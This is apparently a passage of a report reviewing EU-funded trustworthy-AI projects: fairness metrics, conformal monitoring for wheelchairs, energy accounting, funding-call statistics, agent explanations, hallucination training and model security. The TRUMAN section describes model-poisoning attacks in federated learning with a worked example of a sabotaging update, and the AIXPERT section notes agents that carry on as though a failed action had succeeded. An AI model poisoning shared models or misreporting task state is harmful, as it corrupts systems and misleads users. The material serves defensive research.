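AutoFair's partners didn't settle on a single definition of fairness. They planned to let users compare several definitions and choose between them. A common one is group parity, which limits the difference between two groups' chances of a favourable decision. If $\hat{Y}=1$ means that a model accepts an applicant and $A$ is the applicant's group, the condition is

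$$\bigl|\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)\,\bigr| \le \delta .$$

CORDIS's *Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence with Guarantees* describes two ways of using such conditions. Developers can impose a limit as a hard constraint during training, so that the software looks for the most accurate model that satisfies it. Or they can show users of an existing system its trade-offs. A hard constraint is stronger than the usual penalty for unfairness, because training can't exceed the limit to gain accuracy. But the gap may still widen if future applicants differ from those in the training data.

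An example shows why the user has to choose between accuracy and equal acceptance rates. If 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B are qualified, a perfectly accurate model accepts those 70 people, which leaves a gap of 30 percentage points between the groups' acceptance rates. Reducing the gap to 10 points requires at least 20 wrong decisions, and closing it requires at least 30, such as rejecting 15 qualified people from group A and accepting 15 unqualified people from group B. The best available compromises form a curve called a Pareto front. AutoFair's partners developed ways to calculate and display such fronts, which become hard to draw with more than two or three objectives.

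People who think the qualification itself reflects past discrimination may accept the wrong decisions or not count them as wrong. Those who trust the qualification will probably prefer a different condition, such as equal acceptance rates among qualified applicants, which the perfect model already satisfies. The mathematics can show what is lost under each choice, but not which view is right.

The partners also worked on systems with several components, which can be unfair even if each component is fair. Suppose a CV filter and an interview-scoring model would each accept half the applicants from group A and half from group B. If both models accept the same people in group A but opposite halves of group B, requiring applicants to pass both accepts half of group A and nobody from group B. AutoFair aimed to develop methods that preserve fairness guarantees when developers combine components.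 Some of its methods use randomisation, including one for fair rankings that doesn't require data on which group a person belongs to, which many companies don't hold.

The researchers used counterfactual explanations for audits. These explanations identify a change to an application that would have reversed the decision. CORDIS lists a 2023 paper by Kavouras and colleagues on counterfactuals for subgroups. Auditors can use these explanations to find differences between groups that acceptance rates don't show. If rejected applicants in one group typically need one more year of experience and those in another need four, acceptance is much harder for the second group to achieve, even if the model accepts the same share of both.

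The industrial use cases were realistic. Workable runs a hiring platform, and Dateio processes card data in 20 markets to target cash-back offers at banks' customers. The advertising case was about gender inequality, according to CORDIS's *Exploring the ethical use of AI*. The project also planned open-source toolkits, model contract clauses and "living labs", in which public authorities, businesses and non-governmental organisations would discuss each use case. The partners had 20 journal and conference papers accepted by March 2024, but the report from that time doesn't compare fairness at either company before and after using the methods, so it's hard to tell how much of the mathematics works in a real hiring process.

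### REXASI-PRO: wheelchairs and drones

REXASI-PRO's partners wanted autonomous wheelchairs and flying robots to work together to help people with reduced mobility. Besides certifying robustness, they planned to train the robots to move considerately among people and to monitor them in operation, according to CORDIS's *Framework for safe, green and reliable robotics*. *This self-driving wheelchair may help people with disabilities cross the road* (Min, 2024) reports that a deep neural network interprets the sensor data and helps control the wheelchair's motors.

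The monitoring uses conformal prediction, a way of attaching a statistical guarantee to forecasts from almost any model. Suppose that the wheelchair should stay at least half a metre from pedestrians for the next five seconds. A model forecasts the margin, meaning how far the wheelchair will stay outside that limit. In its simplest form, the method then works as follows:

1. Engineers record 99 calibration runs and note by how much the model overestimated the margin in each.
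2. They sort these errors from lowest to highest and take the 95th, which might be 30 centimetres.
3. During operation, the monitor subtracts 30 centimetres from every forecast. A forecast margin of 40 centimetres leaves 10, so the wheelchair can continue. A forecast of 20 centimetres leaves less than zero, so the monitor raises an alarm.

If new runs resemble the calibration runs, the true margin will be at least as large as the corrected one in 95% of cases. The main attraction of this guarantee is that it needs no assumptions about the inside of the neural network. But it's an average over all runs, so the monitor could fail much more often in a crowded station if it fails less often in empty corridors. One failure in 20 is also far too many when a failure may mean a collision. A 99.9% guarantee by the same method requires at least 999 calibration runs. CORDIS lists two papers by Cairoli,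 Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) on this type of monitoring, one of them about formal requirements for how a system behaves over time.

Simulation is the best-documented setting for the project's tests. The picture with Min's article, from the German research centre DFKI, shows the wheelchair and its drone assistant in a simulated scene. Overdata's *REXASI-PRO* (2025), a magazine about the project, covers coordinating drones as they explore an unknown area, flying robots indoors, safe navigation, a modular framework for robot navigation and simulation, and a wearable sensor that detects heart rate and activity.

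There is much less on record about tests with intended users. No title among the 13 publications that CORDIS lists for the project refers to a trial with wheelchair users, and one of the publications is about detecting bleeding in brain scans. The partners may have run such trials and described them elsewhere. Such trials would be very important because a wheelchair can keep a safe distance from everyone and still frighten its passenger, or stop so often that nobody wants to use it.

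### SustainML and TALON: saving energy

SustainML's partners built an assistant that helps developers choose models that use less energy. CORDIS's *Application Aware, Life-Cycle Oriented Model-Hardware Co-Design Framework* explains how it works. A developer describes a task in words, and the software turns the description into a graph of connected parts. It then searches a knowledge graph of tasks and models and suggests several candidates, which the developer can adjust. A language model helped to fill the knowledge graph from public sites such as Hugging Face, and human experts checked the entries. The assistant retrieves its suggestions from the knowledge graph to keep the language model from making them up.

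The project considered a model's whole life cycle, from early experiments to daily use. As a rough formula, the total energy is

$$E = E_{\text{trials}} + E_{\text{training}} + N e ,$$

where $N$ is the number of predictions and $e$ the energy for each. Suppose that a team makes 20 trial runs at 10 kWh each, spends 100 kWh on final training and then makes a million predictions at 0.1 Wh each. The total is 400 kWh. Skipping half of the trials saves 25%, and halving the energy per prediction saves only 12.5%. With 100 million predictions the order reverses: a more efficient model saves almost half of the total, and skipping trials saves about 1%. A claimed saving therefore means little without the baseline and the expected amount of use.

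The report on SustainML's first 18 months gives no measured saving. The partners had a first test version of the assistant, but it lacked the large database of models and hardware they had planned. They had also developed three training methods, which reduce the number of examples, the need for labelled data and the use of memory. They worked with UPMEM memory chips that contain small processors, which reduces the energy needed to move data. A planned chip for language models would perform up to 32 trillion operations per second, but at that stage the partners had only a simulator to evaluate it.

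CORDIS lists several project papers on energy, including one by Bakhtiarifard, Igel and Selvan (2024) on benchmarks for finding energy-efficient network designs and one by Geißler and colleagues (2024) on how different network set-ups affect the energy demand of training. Studies like these can show that one model uses less energy than another. Showing that the assistant itself saves energy would require giving developers the same task with and without it and measuring the total energy used, including by the assistant's language model.

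TALON's partners addressed energy use by dividing work between the cloud and edge devices, such as factory cameras. Their orchestrator determines where to place data, algorithms and models. For example, if a camera needs 2 joules to analyse an image itself and 1 joule to send it to a server, sending the image halves the camera's energy use. But if the server then uses 3 joules for the analysis, the whole system uses twice as much energy as it would if the camera did the work. The right choice also depends on delay, because sending data over the network may take too long for a safety warning.

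TALON also used few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new task from a handful of examples. CORDIS's *Autonomous and Self-organized Artificial Intelligent Orchestrator for a Greener Industry 4.0* reports that these models use less energy without losing accuracy, but gives no figure or baseline. The partners were still integrating the models into the platform at the time. CORDIS lists a 2024 paper by Tsoumplekas and colleagues that evaluates the energy efficiency of few-shot learning for object detection in industrial settings, and a 2025 paper by Comella and colleagues on the orchestrator.

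CORDIS's *Innovative AI architecture for next-generation industry* sets no numerical energy target for TALON, though it promises an evaluation in simulation and four real-world pilots. A fair comparison in those pilots would have to count the energy used by the whole platform, including its blockchain for security and its digital twins (virtual copies of physical systems), because a lighter AI model doesn't necessarily reduce a factory's total energy use.

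## The calls of 2023 and 2024 and their projects

After 2021 the Commission covered energy efficiency and robustness in separate topics. The 2023 topic was about AI that needs less data and energy, and the 2024 topic was about explanation and robustness. Competition for the 2024 grants was so strong that only proposals with full marks received funding.

### Efficient AI in 2023

The 2023 topic had a budget of €35 million for five grants and drew 49 proposals by its deadline of 29 March, according to Ideal-ist's *Efficient trustworthy AI*. If the Commission awarded all five, about one proposal in ten succeeded.

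Applicants had to choose one of two areas as their main focus. One was the automatic preparation of training data, including cleaning, labelling and the use of synthetic data in place of sensitive records. The other was lighter models that learn from fewer examples. To cover both areas, the Commission promised a grant to the highest-ranked proposal in each if it passed the quality thresholds, according to EuroAccess' *Efficient trustworthy AI*, an entry in a guide to EU funding.

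The official text, in CORDIS's *Efficient trustworthy AI*, mentions the AI Act, unlike the 2021 text. Projects had to document the origin of their data well enough to comply with the Act. The Commission wanted projects to maximise robustness along with accuracy, but did not ask for guarantees.

EXTRA-BRAIN is probably one of the funded projects. Its partners are developing neural networks that imitate the brain's selective attention and can learn from a few examples, which closely matches the second focus area. They plan to test the networks in robots, digital finance and telecommunications, according to *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026), an article by HaDEA, the EU agency that manages such grants.

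### A topic cancelled and rewritten

For the next round, the Commission had planned a €30 million topic called "Explainable and Robust AI". On 19 October 2023 it announced that it intended to cancel the topic, and it did so on 15 November, the day applications were due to open. In notices that Ideal-ist reproduces, the Commission said it was considering new topics to keep up with the rapid development of AI, possibly on generative AI and foundation models. It also cancelled a €20 million topic on collaboration between people and machines.

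The replacement, HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-03-02, opened on 23 April 2024 with the same title and half the budget. The new call had a total budget of €72.5 million. About €50 million of this was probably for a topic on large AI models, judging by the budgets of the other three topics. The Commission was therefore planning to spend more on AI than before the cancellation, but much less on making it robust and explainable.

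Most of the topic's text stayed the same. The main changes were additions:

| Part of the text | Cancelled version | Added in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcomes | More robust or more explainable AI systems | Generative AI models, in both outcomes |
| Reasons for the research | The general need for trustworthy AI | The growth of generative AI, its hallucinations and the difficulty of explaining it |
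| Learning methods | Transformers, reinforcement learning and federated learning, among others | Alternatives to transformers, self-supervised learning, fine-tuning of foundation models |
| Hybrid methods | Learning combined with knowledge and reasoning | Neurosymbolic methods |
| Expertise | Relevant disciplines | Knowledge of specific sectors' use cases |

The most striking addition is about explanation. The Commission wrote in the official text on CORDIS that understanding the reasons for a generative model's output "is normally not possible with current explainable AI methods". It still wanted projects to start at TRL 2 or 3, with at least a formulated concept, and reach TRL 4 or 5. This was an ambitious timetable for explaining large language models. But applicants had to contribute to only one of the two outcomes, so they could concentrate on robustness.

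The Commission also asked for "known verifiability and reproducibility". This is a weaker condition than the guaranteed or verifiable levels of performance it wanted in 2021, because a team can know that its system is impossible to verify.

Projects from both the 2023 and 2024 topics also had to contribute to a separately funded open innovation challenge, and their researchers were expected to take part. This partly made up for the lack of common benchmarks in 2021, since a shared competition could make results easier to compare, although each project still chose its own indicators.

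### 131 proposals for three grants

Under the standard rules, a perfect proposal gets 15 points, 5 for each of the three criteria. Experts could give half points, so the only possible totals at the top were 14, 14.5 and 15. Ideal-ist has the results:

| Result | Proposals |
|---|---|
| 14 to 15 points | 14 |
| 13 to 13.5 points | 20 |
| 10 to 12.5 points | 58 |
| Below the quality threshold | 34 |
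| Ineligible | 5 |
| **Total** | **131** |

Three of the 131 proposals (2.3%) won grants. The cut-off for funding was 15, so a proposal that scored 5 for excellence, 5 for impact and 4.5 for implementation could win a grant only if it was the one on the reserve list and a winner dropped out.

The 92 proposals above the quality threshold requested €673 million, about 45 times the budget. At the average of €7.3 million each, funding all 14 in the top group would have cost roughly €100 million, and the cancelled topic's €30 million would have paid for only four proposals.

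The Commission had planned two grants of €7.5 million. It awarded three, with a combined EU contribution of €21.4 million, according to Karlstad University's *New research project on trustworthy and human-centric AI* (2025). Without the extra money, a proposal with a perfect score would have gone unfunded.

| Topic | Budget | Proposals | Planned grants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €36 million | 38 | 9 | 24% |
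| 2023 | €35 million | 49 | 5 | About 10%, if all five were awarded |
| 2024 | €15 million | 131 | 2 (3 awarded) | 2.3% |

The smaller budget explains only part of the fall in the success rate. If the 2024 call had awarded nine grants, as in 2021, its success rate would still have been about 7%.

### What half a point can measure

One objection, which has experimental support, is that reviewers can't reliably tell a proposal worth 15 points from one worth 14.5. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, all of which eventually won funding. Two scores for the same application were, on average, no closer than two scores for different applications. As in the EU calls, the study compared strong proposals with each other, but it measured individual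 scores in medical research. The EU's experts discuss each proposal and agree on a score, which may remove some of the noise.

A simple model shows how much luck the 2024 result could contain. Suppose that the 14 top proposals were equally good and that each had a 60% chance of a 5 on any criterion and a 40% chance of a 4.5. If the three scores were independent, the chance of full marks would be

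$$0.6^3 \approx 0.22 ,$$

so about three of the 14 would get 15 points, as three or more did. A second panel would then choose mostly different winners. The same scores are also what one would see if the experts had correctly identified the three best proposals. Only a second, independent scoring could tell these explanations apart.

Two independent observers rated the quality of the evaluation "very good" and found the process fair, efficient and effective. They followed it remotely, reading documents in the Commission's system and attending meetings by video. Their task was to check whether the experts and staff followed the rules, so their finding is good evidence against favouritism or carelessness, but little evidence of whether another careful panel would have agreed. They recommended further strengthening and harmonising the scoring procedures, and returning to in-person meetings to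 make the consensus phase more efficient.

The objection is much weaker lower down the ranking, because experts who can't separate 14.5 from 15 may still be good at separating 15 from 10. There is also no evidence that the three winners were worse than the proposals that narrowly lost. The wasted work is harder to defend, since applicants could submit up to 45 pages and the 128 unsuccessful consortia may have written more than 5,000 pages between them. A two-stage procedure, with a short outline first, would have spared many of them most of this work, but the process would have taken longer. Drawing lots among the top 14 would have better reflected the uncertainty in the scores, but it would not have funded more research.

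### AIXPERT: explaining agents

The three winners were AIXPERT, TRUMAN and RobustifAI. CORDIS lists them under the 2024 call, and their budgets fit this topic much better than the topic on large AI models, where proposals averaged €23 million.

AIXPERT has 17 partners, including two from the earlier projects. Workable, which tested AutoFair's methods on its hiring platform, is one, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which coordinated SAFEXPLAIN, is another. The partners plan a platform of AI agents that can be put around any model, whatever its internal design, to make it explainable and accountable. CORDIS's *Building trustworthy, explainable and accountable AI across models* describes three layers:

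- The Agent-World Interface Layer coordinates the agents and connects them to outside sources of knowledge.
- The Dialogue Mediation Layer controls communication between agents and with users.
- The Cognitive Foundation Layer supplies the underlying abilities, using foundation models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.

Pilots are planned in healthcare, recruitment, manufacturing, educational robotics and the creative industries. The design is appealing because a company could change its model without rebuilding the explanations. Its drawback is that software around a model can record the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, but not necessarily why the model made a choice.

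*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026), one of the project's first papers, compares two ways of explaining AI. One is attribution, which uses methods such as SHAP and LIME to estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. These methods worked well on an ordinary classification task, where the rankings of features were stable (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings). But an agent may take dozens of steps, and a list of important features doesn't show at which step the agent went wrong.

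For agents, the researchers used logs instead. A language model read the record of each run, without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and marked which rules of good behaviour the agent had broken. One of these was keeping track of the state of the task. An agent breaks it if, for example, it continues as though it had cancelled a flight when the cancellation failed. Such inconsistencies were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. If half of all runs failed, a run with this fault would have a

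$$\frac{2.7}{2.7+1} \approx 73\%$$

chance of being a failure. That makes the fault a useful warning sign. The paper also reports that it reduces the probability of success by 49%, but this is an association, and difficult tasks may cause both the inconsistency and the failure. The method finds the step at which a run broke down. It doesn't explain what inside the model caused the mistake, which Chaduvula and colleagues expressly leave out of their scope.

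### AIXPERT: fewer hallucinations

Another AIXPERT paper deals with hallucination, which the Commission had added to the topic in 2024. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) modified direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. But people often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a correct one, so the training can reward made-up answers.

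The new method, F-DPO, labels each answer as factual or hallucinated and makes two changes:

1. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them.
2. If only the rejected answer is hallucinated, it makes the model learn more from the pair.

Let $m$ measure how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than it did before training. The loss for one pair is

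$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary DPO. The researchers' main results use $\lambda = 100$. To see the effect, take $\beta = 0.1$ and a model that has already reached $m = 20$. Ordinary DPO would now give the pair only 12% of the maximum weight, because the model has mostly learned it. F-DPO still gives it almost 100%, so the model keeps learning to avoid the hallucinated answer.

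The researchers trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the share of answers with noticeable factual errors:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
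| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven models, and ordinary DPO made five of them worse. Gemma-2-2B hallucinated more after F-DPO than before any of this training, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all models.

A bigger weakness is that the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the training answers and judged the results. A model trained this way may partly learn to match GPT-4o-mini's judgements, including its mistakes. TruthfulQA, a separate test with reference answers, gives some reassurance. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 50% to 58.5% on its single-answer questions, though this gain is much smaller than the ninefold reduction in the table.

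AIXPERT's other early work includes SONIC-O1, a benchmark for models that interpret video and sound, with 4,958 human-checked annotations, according to *Papers*, a list by the Vector Institute, the project's Canadian partner. The institute has released tools for detecting bias in text, images and datasets, according to its *Updates*. CORDIS's *An agentic, multi-layer, GenAI-powered backbone to make an AI system explainable* lists the project's first three public deliverables: a review of existing explanation methods, a definition of the pilots and users' requirements, and a design handbook for explainable systems. These deliverables prepare for the platform but don't yet test it.

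### TRUMAN: defences against attack

TRUMAN began in July 2025 at Eurecom, a research centre in the south of France, and runs until 2028. Its twelve members study attacks meant to corrupt a model, extract private data from it or make it unfair. According to TRUMAN's *Objectives*, they plan to design both new attacks and defences, concentrating on language models, knowledge graphs and models that keep learning after deployment.

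Much of the work involves federated learning, which protects privacy but makes sabotage easier, because nobody can inspect the data behind each participant's contribution to the shared model. If nine honest participants each propose raising a weight in the model by 1 and an attacker proposes lowering it by 100, the average change is −9.1, so the attack succeeds. Using the median change, which is 1, defeats the attack. But the median would also exclude the contribution of an honest hospital whose patients are unusual, and the model may then work badly for such patients.

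Privacy and fairness can conflict in a similar way. TRUMAN's partners intend to use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell much about any one person from the result. Formally, a method $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set of results $S$,

$$P(M(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S) .$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and more noise. For a simple count, the standard method with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ produces an average error of 10 people. That is 1% of a group of 1,000 but half of a group of 20, so minorities get the least accurate results. The partners want to limit this trade-off, drawing on recent research that suggests careful design can do so.

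The TRUMAN team also plans to study how to explain the defences. Some of its members previously found that people better understood explanations of what a security technology does, but had more trust in explanations of how it works. The team will test combinations of the two with users of different ages, education and cultural backgrounds, in at least two rounds.

The project has four use cases: market research on household life, detection of phishing websites, detection of fraud by bank employees, and a chatbot that coaches people with Parkinson's disease. The chatbot is probably the hardest to make safe, since it combines sensitive health data with a language model that may give wrong advice. In June 2026 HaDEA said the tests in all four sectors were still to come.

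### RobustifAI: generative AI in physical systems

RobustifAI, coordinated by the University of Liverpool, started on 1 June 2025 with a total budget of €9.3 million for 36 months, according to TU Wien Informatics' *RobustifAI Launch!* (2025). Masaryk University's *Robustifying Generative AI Through Human-Centric Integration of Neural and Symbolic Methods* lists Thales, Siemens and the German Aerospace Center among the partners. The project focuses on generative AI in systems where people work with physical machines, because a wrong output there can cause an accident.

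The project's objective on CORDIS distinguishes technical, operational and user robustness. The partners plan to build human needs into neural models, combine the models with symbolic methods and let the resulting systems adapt to new surroundings and users. Combining neural models with symbolic methods continues EVENFLOW's approach, but with networks that are much harder to verify. EVENFLOW's networks had only a few fixed outputs, whereas a language model can produce an enormous number of different sentences, many with the same meaning, so it is hard even to state the property to be proved.

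Adaptation makes verification even harder, because a proof about one version of a model may no longer hold after an update. A more practical option is to let the generative model propose actions and have a smaller, verified component reject the unsafe ones. This approach resembles the safety architectures of SAFEXPLAIN. Like the proofs in TUPLES, it depends on someone's list of what counts as unsafe.

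*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from June 2026, is an early publication with RobustifAI funding. It also acknowledges grants from the European Research Council and Austrian and Czech funders, so it is only partly a product of the project.

### Related topics in 2025

Two topics from 2025 continue parts of this research. According to Ideal-ist, one of them, on software engineering for AI and generative AI, refers to the 2024 topic among related earlier ones. Its projects start at TRL 4 and should reach TRL 6, a demonstration in a relevant environment, so it is a natural next step for methods from the 2024 projects, which should finish at TRL 4 or 5.

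The other topic covers better learning strategies for general-purpose AI. *CEREBRA-AI project bid*, for example, promises general-purpose AI that is explainable and keeps learning. Its consortium applied in September 2025, only three months after RobustifAI started, so it could not build on results from the 2024 projects.
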